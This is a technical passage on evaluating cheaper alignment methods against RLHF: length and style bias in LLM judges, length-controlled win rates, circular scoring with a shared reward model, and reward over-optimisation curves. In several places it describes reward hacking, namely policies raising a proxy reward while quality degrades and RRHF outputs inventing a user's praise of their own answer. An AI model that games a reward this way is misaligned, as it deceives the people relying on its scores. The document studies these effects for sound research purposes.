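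$$P(m \text{ wins on } x) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\!\big(\tfrac{\mathrm{len}(y_m)-\mathrm{len}(y_b)}{s}\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

The first term is the tested model's general advantage. In the second, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences across prompts, and $\phi$ measures how strongly length affects this pair's results. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the first hundred extra words have more effect than the fifth hundred. The last term adjusts for prompts that are unusually hard for the baseline, and $\gamma_x$ is estimated from all the models on the leaderboard.

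If both responses are equally long, the length term is zero. Averaging what remains gives the length-controlled win rate:

$$\text{WR}_{\text{LC}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\Big]$$

In this example, the coefficients are invented and the baseline is a full RLHF model. A cheaper method's responses are as long as the baseline's on half the prompts and 200 words longer on the other half. The standard deviation of these differences is 100 words, so the scaled difference is 0 or 2. Let $\theta_m-\theta_b=-0.5$, $\phi=1.04$ and the prompt term be zero. The cheaper method wins 38% of the time when the lengths are equal. When its response is longer, the length term adds $1.04\times\tanh(2)\approx1.0$, and it wins 62% of the time. Its raw win rate is 50%, an apparent tie with RLHF, but its length-controlled win rate is 38%.

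Corrections this large occurred on the real leaderboard. A Mistral model trained with DPO and sampled with best-of-16 had a raw win rate of 34.9% against GPT-4 Turbo. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose responses were less than half as long, had a raw win rate of 15.8%. After correction, the two were nearly equal, at 30.0% and 30.2%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the measure by asking models to be as concise or as detailed as possible, which should barely change a robust score.

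| Model | Raw: concise → detailed | Gap in points | Corrected: concise → detailed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 64.3% | 41.4 | 41.9% → 51.6% | 9.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 24.6% | 10.9 | 23.0% → 23.2% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4% → 23.2% | 13.8 | 21.6% → 33.8% | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 24.4% | 15.2 | 18.2% → 30.3% | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% → 12.8% | 5.4 | 15.8% → 22.0% | 6.2 |

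The average variation relative to the size of the scores fell from 25% to 10%. The improvement in percentage points was uneven. The gap between concise and detailed responses shrank from 41 points to 10 for GPT-4 Turbo, but only from 15 to 12 for Claude 2.1, and it grew slightly for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a model told to be brief can leave out useful information.

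The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This is encouraging, but the improvement had a p-value of 0.07, and the arena's voters also prefer long responses.

### Where the correction falls short

The regression estimates the effect of length by comparing prompts on which a model wrote much more than the baseline with prompts on which it did not. If the model always writes much more, there are no prompts of the second kind. Suppose a policy exceeds the baseline by 200 words on average, with a standard deviation of 50. On most prompts the scaled difference lies between 2 and 6, and its tanh between 0.96 and 1.00. The length term is then almost constant, so the regression can hardly separate the effect of length from the model's general advantage.

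Dubois and colleagues also penalise large values of $\phi$, so the regression attributes results to the model before it attributes them to length. They added the penalty because a developer could otherwise raise a model's score by truncating its bad responses to a few characters, which leads the regression to attribute their failure to their length. This trick raised a GPT-4 model's score from 3.7% to 25.9% without the penalty and to 12.2% with it. They found that the penalty made almost no difference to ordinary models, but if it has any effect on a policy that is always wordy, it weakens the correction.

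Lambert described such a case in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*. He reported that the PPO models from the study he co-wrote with Ivison and colleagues scored highly on length-controlled AlpacaEval but were still "extremely yappy and a little unhinged". This is one experienced reader's impression, without measured lengths. The regression's blind spot may explain the high scores, but the judge may also have liked the content. Either way, a high corrected score does not mean that a model writes responses of a sensible length.

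### Matching lengths instead

Another approach is to match responses by length before the judge compares them. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song et al., 2024) introduces AdapAlpaca, which has five GPT-4 reference answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, one in each 200-word band from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. The judge compares each response with the reference in the same band.

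They used it on Tülu 2 models before and after DPO. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 references.

| Size | Words: SFT → DPO | AlpacaEval: SFT → DPO | AdapAlpaca: SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 → 283 | 3.6% → 8.3% | 5.8% → 9.0% |
| 13B | 193 → 277 | 4.4% → 10.8% | 8.1% → 13.2% |
| 70B | 184 → 267 | 7.3% → 15.7% | 10.9% → 17.9% |

DPO still raised win rates when response lengths matched, but by about 1.4 points less at each model size. Because these models rarely beat GPT-4, that difference is substantial. At 7 billion parameters, DPO multiplied the odds of winning by 2.4 on AlpacaEval but by only 1.6 on the length-matched AdapAlpaca.

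The matching is coarse, since a 210-word response can be paired with a 390-word reference. It also often gives the SFT and DPO models different references, which makes their win rates harder to compare. Researchers testing a cheaper method against RLHF could avoid the second problem by having the judge compare the two models' responses directly and analysing the pairs of similar length. Asking both models for 200 words may not work, because Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, found that fine-tuned models consistently struggled to follow explicit length instructions.

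### When longer responses are better

All these corrections can go too far, because a response may be longer for a good reason. A recipe that includes the oven temperature is both longer and better than one that leaves it out. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes of its own method that people often favour detail and sometimes ask for it, so zero correlation between reward and length may be the wrong target.

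Hu and colleagues argue that length matters mainly because longer responses usually contain more information. In their test, a GPT-4 response repeated three times lost to a single copy more often than it won. They also had people and a GPT-4 judge compare GPT-4's normal responses with those it wrote under other instructions.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | People | Judge | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched lengths |
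|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

People favoured detail about as strongly as the judge did, so a preference for length isn't just a defect of model judges. Hu and colleagues conclude from the gap between the first and third columns that the length-controlled win rate is unreliable. That comparison is unfair, because the measure estimates preferences at equal length and the people in the first column saw responses of unequal length. The last column is a better test. The corrected rate is within 2 points of it for detailed responses, but almost 10 points too low for the third instruction, where it turns a clear win into a tie. The correction seems to have removed part of a real improvement along with the effect of length.

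The regression removes the effect of anything that varies with length, whether padding or useful facts. Matching responses by length still rewards a model for saying more within a given length, but not for choosing the right length. For example, a model that answers a yes-or-no question in one sentence gets no credit for being brief if the reference is equally short.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) sets the narrower goal that a reward model should never score a wrong answer above a right one just because the wrong one is wordier. It uses maths questions, where answers can get longer without becoming more or less correct, and pairs each incorrect answer with a concise correct one and a verbose correct one. Researchers could give a model judge the same test before trusting its win rates, although it works only where correctness is easy to check.

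### Formatting and tone

Headings, bold text and bullet points can also win votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how Chatbot Arena began to correct for them. The arena used a Bradley-Terry regression to turn votes into model ratings. Style control adds four features to that regression, which measure how the two responses differ in length and in their number of headings, bold passages and lists. Each difference is divided by the two responses' total, so a 20-token gap counts for much more between responses of 20 and 40 tokens than between responses of 500 and 520.

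Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.019 to 0.031 for formatting. If one unit is one standard deviation, a response longer than its rival by that much would win about 56% of votes between otherwise equal models. The correction moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

The arena estimates one length effect for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates one for each. A shared effect can correct for a model that is always wordy, because other models provide the comparisons it lacks. But it applies the same penalty per extra word to every model, even one whose extra words improve its answers. LMSYS acknowledged a related problem with step-by-step explanations, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate.

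Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added controls for emoji count and for tone, rated on a five-point scale. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Tone, like length, is sometimes part of what the user wants. Very negative responses also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to insult them.

The site has kept adding to the regression. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it added terms for a bias towards the left-hand response and for an advantage to models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. But a regression can correct only for features that someone has thought to measure. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that model judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment, which is a reason not to treat a style-corrected win rate as a measure of other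 qualities.

### The Llama 4 arena variant

In April 2025, a dispute over Meta's Llama 4 Maverick showed how far a developer could fit a model to voters' tastes. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, as the arena was then called, for "an experimental chat version" of the model that people could not download. This version ranked second, or fifth with style control on, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The released model ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

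LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. Its responses in them were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena's statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference". LMArena also tightened its policies. In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model as experimental. Lambert's *Llama 4* (Interconnects, 2025) called the experimental model's character juvenile and found the released model smart, with a reasonable tone.

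Style control moved the variant down only three places, leaving it 27 places above the released model. The two may have differed in substance as well as style, and The Decoder cautions that score differences between models were often marginal, so the gap may be smaller than it sounds. But style control at the time did not account for emoji or tone, and the variant was among the models that dropped when the arena added them. A win rate for a cheaper method is just as misleading if the researchers release a different checkpoint from the one they tested.

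### What to report

A paper that compares a cheaper method with full RLHF should report the raw win rate, the corrected win rate, and the distribution of response lengths for both models. Average lengths aren't enough, because a model that always writes 200 words has the same average as one that writes 50 words on half the prompts and 350 on the rest. A judge that favors longer responses will treat these two models very differently. The paper should also report separate win rates for prompts where the cheaper method's response was shorter, about the same length, or longer, with the number of prompts in each group. If hardly any pairs have similar lengths, the corrected win rate depends mostly on the regression's assumptions.

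Differences between the raw and corrected win rates can be informative. In the invented example, the raw rate was 50% and the corrected rate 38%, so the cheaper method matches RLHF only if users value its extra words. If the rates had been 42% raw and 50% corrected, the cheaper method would be losing because it writes less, and asking it for more detail might close the gap.

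## Scoring with a reward model

A reward model is simpler to run than a model judge because researchers don't have to write instructions or correct for position bias. To compare a cheaper method with full RLHF, they collect both models' responses to the same held-out prompts, score them all and compare the averages. The result can mislead because the size of a score has no fixed meaning, and because one or both methods may already have used the same reward model to train or to choose responses.

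### What a reward score means

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change a reward model's predictions. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because the model learns only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Suppose an answer to a tax question scores 3 and a poem scores 1. The tax answer may be better of its kind, or the two prompts may have different constants. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, call comparisons of rewards across prompts "meaningless". For convenience, they also subtracted 4.82 from every score of one reward model and 14.4 from every score of another before running PPO, so that the starting policy would score about 0.

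Average rewards are still usable if both models answer the same prompts, because each prompt's constant cancels when you subtract one score from the other. The constants don't cancel if the RLHF score comes from an earlier paper with different test prompts, or if one model's average excludes the prompts on which that model failed.

Scores from different reward models are not comparable. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), one baseline accepts a response if its reward reaches 12.0. In Yuan, Yuan and colleagues' *RRHF* (2023), which used a different reward model, even the responses people preferred averaged −1.24.

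Percentage gains are just as arbitrary. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) report in *ARGS* that their method raised the average reward by 19.56%, to 6.87, so the baseline must have scored about 5.75. If every score were 5 points lower, the same gain of 1.12 points would be about 150%.

The difference in points is more meaningful, since a one-point lead should correspond to a 73% chance of being preferred, but only if the reward model is well calibrated. When Dong and colleagues compared their reward model's predictions with people's choices, the choices were closer to evenly split than the model predicted.

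### When the average and the win rate disagree

Suppose method A scores 5 points higher than method B on 3 prompts and 1 point lower on the other 7. Its average lead is $(3\times5-7\times1)/10=0.8$ points, but it wins only 30% of the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula converts a 5-point lead into a 99.3% chance of being preferred and a 1-point deficit into a 26.9% chance, so A's expected win rate is 48.6%. A paper could report from the same ten pairs of scores that A is better, much worse or about equal.

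The average gives large gaps the most weight. A 10-point lead counts twice as much as a 5-point lead, although it raises the predicted chance of being preferred only from 99.3% to almost 100%. If the RLHF model breaks down on a few prompts, those prompts can decide the result. The 30% figure ignores the size of each gap, so it is safe to use when the scale is unreliable. The expected win rate is the closest of the three to the usual claim that people like two models equally, but it requires a well-calibrated reward model. Researchers can avoid choosing among them by publishing the score difference for every prompt.

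### Scoring with the reward model that chose the response

Using the same reward model to select and judge responses can produce a high win rate even if its scores are pure noise, drawn independently for each response. When best-of-16 is compared with one fresh response from the same policy, each of the 17 responses is equally likely to have the highest score, so best-of-16 wins 16/17 of the time, or 94%. People would prefer its response only 50% of the time, because the selection was random.

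The win rate would also be 94% with a better reward model, because the counting argument holds for any scores without ties. A best-of-16 win rate therefore doesn't measure quality when the same reward model both selects and scores the responses.

To see how much of the improvement is real, we can use a simple model from Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. The reward is the true quality $r^*$ plus independent noise $z$, both normally distributed with variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_z^2$. The expected gain in true quality is then a fixed share $d$ of the gain in reward. This share depends on the reward model's accuracy $a$, which is how often it puts two random responses in the right order:

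$$d=\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_z^2}=\sin^2\!\big(\pi(a-\tfrac12)\big)$$

| Reward model's accuracy | Best-of-16 win rate, same reward model | True win rate | Share of reward gain that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 50% | 0% |
| 68.5% | 94% | 77% | 30% |
| 75% | 94% | 83% | 50% |
| 100% | 94% | 94% | 100% |

The middle rows are close to the accuracies that papers on cheaper methods report. The reported accuracies may be somewhat too low, because human labels contain mistakes too.

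Suppose a second reward model, also 75% accurate but with unrelated noise, scores the same responses. It would give best-of-16 a win rate of about 74%, which is too low because random error pulls win rates towards 50%, as it does with human raters. But if the selection had not improved the responses, the second model would correctly give a win rate of 50%.

### Which methods gain an advantage

Scoring with a reward model favours every method that has used the same model to choose or shape responses. These methods include PPO, best-of-n, training on a reward model's ranking of sampled responses, and reward-guided decoding. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists several reward-guided decoding methods, including ARGS, GenARM, CARDS and PAD.

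DPO on human labels does not use a reward model, so it has no such advantage. It may still share some of the reward model's errors if both were trained on the same preference data, since both can pick up the same accidental patterns in it.

DPO loses this independence when a reward model labels its training pairs. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) sampled five responses to each prompt from the model, then trained it with DPO, using the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. One of their reward models favoured longer responses, and training a Llama 3 model on its labels raised the average response length from 1,967 characters to 2,404. When they removed the effect of length from the scores before labelling, the average was 1,867. The first DPO model had evidently learned the reward model's bias, and the same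 reward model would score it higher for that in a test.

Two methods that use the same reward model do not necessarily benefit from it equally. Best-of-16 may exploit the model's errors more than a PPO run with a strong KL penalty, or less than a long PPO run with a weak penalty.

### Three comparisons with PPO

RRHF, RAFT and ARGS are cheaper alternatives to PPO. The paper that introduced each method scored the results with the same reward model the method had used, but also added a separate check. Each row of the table uses a different reward model, so scores are comparable only within a row.

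| Method | Its average reward | PPO's average reward | Separate check against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | −1.03 | −1.03 | People: 27 wins, 48 ties, 25 losses |
| RAFT | 2.29 | 2.08 | People: 66 wins, 20 ties, 14 losses |
| ARGS | 5.98 | 5.88 | GPT-4: 72% wins or ties |

To train a model with RRHF, Yuan and colleagues collected six responses to each prompt, four from the model itself and two from Anthropic's dialogue dataset, and ranked them with a public reward model. They then trained the policy to give higher-ranked responses a higher average log-probability per token and to imitate the best response. The reward model was only 68.49% accurate on its test set. A variant of RRHF with a different sampling method scored −0.96, about the same as best-of-4 at −0.97.

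Yuan and colleagues argued that using one reward model throughout made the comparison with PPO fair. It was a fair test of which method raises that reward more, which is part of the first meaning of "matches RLHF", but it did not test whether people like the responses equally. They acknowledged that human preferences could differ from the reward model's scores. They also had to cut off responses in which the model wrote an imaginary user's praise for its own answer, which could raise the score.

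RRHF's win rate against PPO in the human comparison is 51%, counting ties as half. This is much better evidence of a rough match than the equal rewards are. The paper describes RRHF as outperforming PPO, but the margin of 27 wins to 25 losses is too small to establish that.

In RAFT, the model generates up to 32 responses to each prompt, trains on the one the reward model scores highest, and repeats the process. Dong and colleagues compared RAFT with two PPO models that had different KL penalties. Seven people compared responses to 100 prompts without knowing which model produced each one, and GPT-4 judged the pairs in both orders.

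| PPO model | PPO's average reward | RAFT win rate, people | RAFT win rate, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger penalty (0.1) | 2.08 | 76% | 66.5% |
| Weaker penalty (0.05) | 2.16 | 56% | 70.5% |

Both checks favoured RAFT, so its higher reward was not just an effect of the shared reward model. But how strongly people preferred RAFT depended heavily on which PPO model it was compared with. RAFT's lead of 0.22 points over the first PPO model would predict a win rate of about 55%, but its win rate among people was 76%. A shared reward model can therefore understate the difference between two methods that optimised it. Length may explain part of the human result, since RAFT's responses were more than a fifth longer than either PPO model's and the researchers did not correct for this.

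**ARGS.** At each step, ARGS takes the most likely next tokens, usually ten of them, and adds a weighted reward to each one's score:

$$s(v)=\mathrm{LM}(v\mid x_{<t})+w\,r([x_{<t},v])$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, $v$ is a possible next token and $\mathrm{LM}$ is the language model's own score for it. The method picks the token with the highest total. Khanov and colleagues chose the weight $w$ that gave the highest average reward on validation prompts, which fitted the method even more closely to the reward model that scored it.

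The comparison of ARGS with PPO and DPO used Stanford Human Preferences, the dataset on which neither RLAIF nor RLHF clearly improved on the SFT model after correction for length. DPO scored 5.65, lower than both ARGS and PPO. It was the only one of the three methods that did not use the reward model, so its lower score is weak evidence that its responses were worse.

GPT-4 also rated ARGS at least as highly as PPO in 72.33% of comparisons. Like LIMA's "equivalent or preferred" figures, this gives full credit for ties. Counting each tie as half a win, the win rate could be anywhere from 36% to 72%, depending on the unknown number of ties. In another experiment, which came closer to independent scoring, Khanov and colleagues steered ARGS with a 125-million-parameter reward model and scored the results with a 350-million-parameter one. ARGS still beat ordinary decoding, but both reward models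 came from the same family and were trained on the same dataset, so they probably shared some errors.

### Choosing an independent scorer

An independent scorer should make different mistakes from the reward model used in training or selection. A different name doesn't guarantee this, because differently named reward models can share a base model. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examined ten reward models, and the leading ones it lists all come from the Gemma 2 or Llama 3 families. Yet the models ranked individual tokens very differently, even when they came from the same developer. A shared base model is therefore a reason to suspect that two scorers are alike, but it doesn't prove it.

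Researchers should look for a second reward model with a different base model and different preference data, then measure how much its errors overlap with the first model's. Suppose each reward model disagrees with the human label on 25% of a set of pairs. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 6% of the pairs. If both are wrong on 18%, most of their errors are shared. Some overlap is unavoidable, because when a human label is mistaken, two reward models that judge the pair correctly are both counted as wrong.

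Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that RLHF can work much worse if the reward model and the policy come from different model lineages. So a reward model related to the policy is a sensible choice for training, but an unrelated one is safer for the final comparison.

The top reward model on a leaderboard may also not be a neutral scorer, because other researchers may have used it to build their methods. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest score in *RewardBench 2*, and *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* used the same model for its experiments.

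The most informative design is to score every method with several reward models, including the one used in training. The win rates below, which are against the SFT model, are invented.

| Method | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 | Reward model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained on reward model 1 | 85% | 73% | 72% |
| Best-of-16, selected by reward model 1 | 94% | 74% | 74% |
| DPO on human labels | 73% | 72% | 74% |

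A paper that reported only the first column would put DPO 12 points behind PPO and 21 behind best-of-16, but in the other two columns all three methods are within 2 points of one another. PPO and best-of-16 lose much of their lead over the SFT model when the scorer changes, while DPO's results stay about the same. We would expect this if the first column were circular.

Using more reward models does not remove a bias they all share. Huang and colleagues tested ten of the highest-ranked reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and found a marked preference for longer responses in eight. Three reward models may therefore agree only because they all favour the method that produces longer responses, so the results should still be analysed by response length.

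### What reward-model benchmarks show

Researchers often justify their choice of reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. The original *RewardBench* (2024) measures how often a reward model gives the higher score to the better of two responses. Its 2,985 prompts cover ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

Wen and colleagues tested whether this kind of accuracy predicts how good a policy will be after training against the reward model. They trained ten reward models on the same data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn stood in for true human preferences, and each of the other nine served as an imperfect version of it, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they optimised one policy against the imperfect model and another against the stand-in, then compared how much each policy's score from the stand-in had improved.

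More accurate reward models generally produced better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. But reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality. Accuracy on one kind of prompt was sometimes almost useless for predicting how well the policy did on that kind. For maths prompts, the correlation was 0.61 for best-of-n but only 0.15 for PPO. Measuring accuracy with five responses per prompt instead of two made it a slightly better predictor.

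The relationship may be weaker still among the best reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. This may be because the best models had little room left to differ on the benchmark, so the remaining gaps in their scores reflected its quirks.

Malik and colleagues made the test harder. On most of the 1,865 prompts, a reward model must now pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original test. One section checks that a reward model gives similar scores to equally correct answers, such as "red" and "green" when the user asks for a colour of the rainbow. The new scores correlate strongly with best-of-n results but are a less complete guide to PPO results, partly because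 of the lineage effect.

The overall score can hide a weakness that matters for a particular comparison. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 94.2% on safety but 40.3% on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". If a cheaper method is worse than RLHF at following such instructions, this reward model's scores could easily fail to show it.

These studies mostly measure how useful a reward model is as a target for optimisation. An evaluator needs to know whether the reward model ranks finished models correctly, which Huang and colleagues tested directly. They used eight reward models to rank 184 language models by their responses to AlpacaEval's prompts. They converted the score difference between each response and the baseline's response into a Bradley-Terry probability, then averaged these probabilities to get each language model's win rate.

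The eight reward models' rankings had correlations of 0.84 to 0.91 with Chatbot Arena's human-based ranking of August 2024, compared with 0.94 for a GPT-4 judge. Huang and colleagues then estimated the typical reward for each response length and subtracted it from the scores. This raised the correlation for six of the models, in one case from 0.91 to 0.95, and lowered it for the other two. A simpler correction of subtracting 0.001 points per character left one model's correlation at 0.84 but lowered another's from 0.91 to 0.64. The researchers attribute this inconsistency to the reward models' different scales.

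As with Arena-Hard, high correlations across models of widely different quality don't show that the scorer can distinguish two nearly equal methods. Also, most of the 184 models were presumably not trained on rewards from these eight scorers. A PPO policy is trained on its reward model's scores, so the correlations aren't evidence that the reward model scores that policy accurately.

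## When reward rises and quality falls

A policy trained against a reward model can keep raising its score after its responses have started to get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. They asked a policy for an example of a company that gives back to the community. After very long training, the policy named no company and drifted into phrases such as "ensure quality and quality and ensure compliance". The reward model used in training gave this text 7.1, while a much larger reward model, used as a proxy for human judgment, gave it −0.9. The two scales differ, so the trends matter more than the numbers. The first model's scores rose throughout training, while the second's fell sharply after a few thousand steps.

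Anyone who read that response would reject it. Milder over-optimisation is harder to notice, and it can change which of two methods looks better.

### Tracking two scores at once

Measuring over-optimisation with human raters would require new labels at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by replacing people with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They optimised a policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n, and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout. The policy never had access to the gold score, just as a real policy has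 no direct access to what people think.

With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. One of the test prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten responses, "A sponge" scored highest on a small proxy. Among 100, the top response was about a tornado, with a higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a much lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). Among 30,000, the top response was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. Scores on single prompts are often this erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

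Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where more length helps. Random noise in the reward model can't explain the fall, because with noise alone a fixed share of every gain in reward would be a real gain in quality.

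### Where each curve peaks

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the policy it started from. Gao and colleagues found that these two formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The starting policy scores 0. The constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method. Roughly, $a$ measures how quickly optimisation raises the score at first, and $b$ measures how quickly that benefit shrinks. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so optimisation could go further before quality fell. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

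Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, $a - 2bd = 0$, so the peak is at $d = a/2b$ and its height is $a^2/4b$. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the peak's position, $a/2b$, as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, $a - b\log d - b = 0$, so the peak is at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and its height is $b\,e^{a/b-1}$.

Suppose, with invented values, that $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$ for best-of-n, and $a = 0.56$ and $b = 0.2$ for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n then peaks at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 147 draws. Reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{1.8} \approx 6.05$, a KL divergence of about 37 nats.

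| KL in nats | $d$ | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| 36 | 6 | – | 1.21 |
| 100 | 10 | – | 0.99 |
| 196 | 14 | – | 0.45 |

The dashes mark distances that best-of-n can't reach in practice, since 36 nats would take more than $10^{16}$ draws per prompt.

Suppose a paper compares best-of-n at its peak, where it scores 1.00, with a single reinforcement learning checkpoint. Best-of-n wins if the researchers stopped training at 4 nats, loses at 36, and wins easily at 196. The proxy score rises throughout, so researchers watching it would not see the decline. Training for a standard number of steps doesn't solve the problem either. In the experiments without a KL penalty, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. At that rate, a run that peaks after 1,000 steps would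 fall to 0.45 by about step 2,300.

The example follows the pattern in the real data. There, reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n both to improve and to over-optimise, but its peak gold score was higher.

The formula also suggests that a PPO baseline with a single, fixed reward model may understate how well RLHF works in practice, where developers collect new labels and retrain the reward model as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that covering a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model, adds $b\,d\log k$ to the gold score. With the invented numbers, four rounds would add 1.66 at $d = 6$, more than doubling the score. But Gao and colleagues did not test the assumption that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round.

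### Comparing whole curves

Researchers can avoid depending on one stopping point by training each method at several strengths, saving checkpoints during every run, and plotting quality against KL divergence. The upper edge of each method's points is its reward-KL frontier, the highest reward it reached at each KL divergence. The plot shows which method does better at a given KL divergence, which has the higher peak, and whether a run continued past its peak.

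Rafailov and colleagues used this design in the DPO paper's sentiment experiment, where they trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews positively. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs and scored the policies, so it served as a gold reward model. The 22 runs varied in how strongly they constrained the policy, with KL targets of 3 to 12 nats for PPO and $\beta$ from 0.05 to 5 for DPO. Every 100 steps, the researchers measured average reward and KL on test prompts. DPO's frontier was above all the others, even that of PPO trained directly on the classifier's score.

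This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of two checkpoints, because a badly chosen stopping point can't explain it. But it doesn't show that DPO resists over-optimisation better, since PPO did worse than DPO even in the runs where it had no proxy to over-optimise. The preference labels also matched the final score exactly, which human labels never do. And the score measured only sentiment, so a review that repeated the same praise in every sentence could have scored well.

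The vertical axis of a frontier should also show a score that neither method trained on, for the same reasons that finished models shouldn't be scored with the training reward model. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to PPO, the proxy score rose at every distance but the gold score stayed the same, so a plot of the proxy score would have shown an improvement that didn't exist. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as early stopping, though the researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

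### When equal KL is not equal change

Plotting best-of-n on the same axes requires its KL divergence from the model that generates the responses. Suppose no two responses have the same reward, and let $u$ be the share of the model's responses that score below a given one. For a single random response, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, it has density $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is therefore

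$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 128$, the setting in the DPO paper's dialogue experiment, this is $4.85 - 0.99 = 3.86$ nats. KL grows so slowly with $n$ that even 60,000 draws give only about 10 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. In their example, a model has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. With many draws, best-of-n almost always returns the better one, nearly doubling its probability. The true KL therefore never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases.

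The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to draw the same response twice. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For $n = 128$ and $\delta = 10^{-7}$, this bound is about 0.003 nats, so the formula is accurate for long, open-ended responses. For one-word answers it can greatly overstate the KL, which would make best-of-n look less efficient than it is.

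Estimates for trained policies vary as well. The usual estimate averages the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities over sampled responses, but it is noisy and can be negative. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) instead averages half the squared log-ratio. The two estimates agree when the policy has barely moved. But if the true KL of whole responses is 20 nats, the squared version gives at least 200, because the average of a square is never less than the square of the average. KL values from different papers may therefore not be comparable on one plot unless the papers calculated them the same way.

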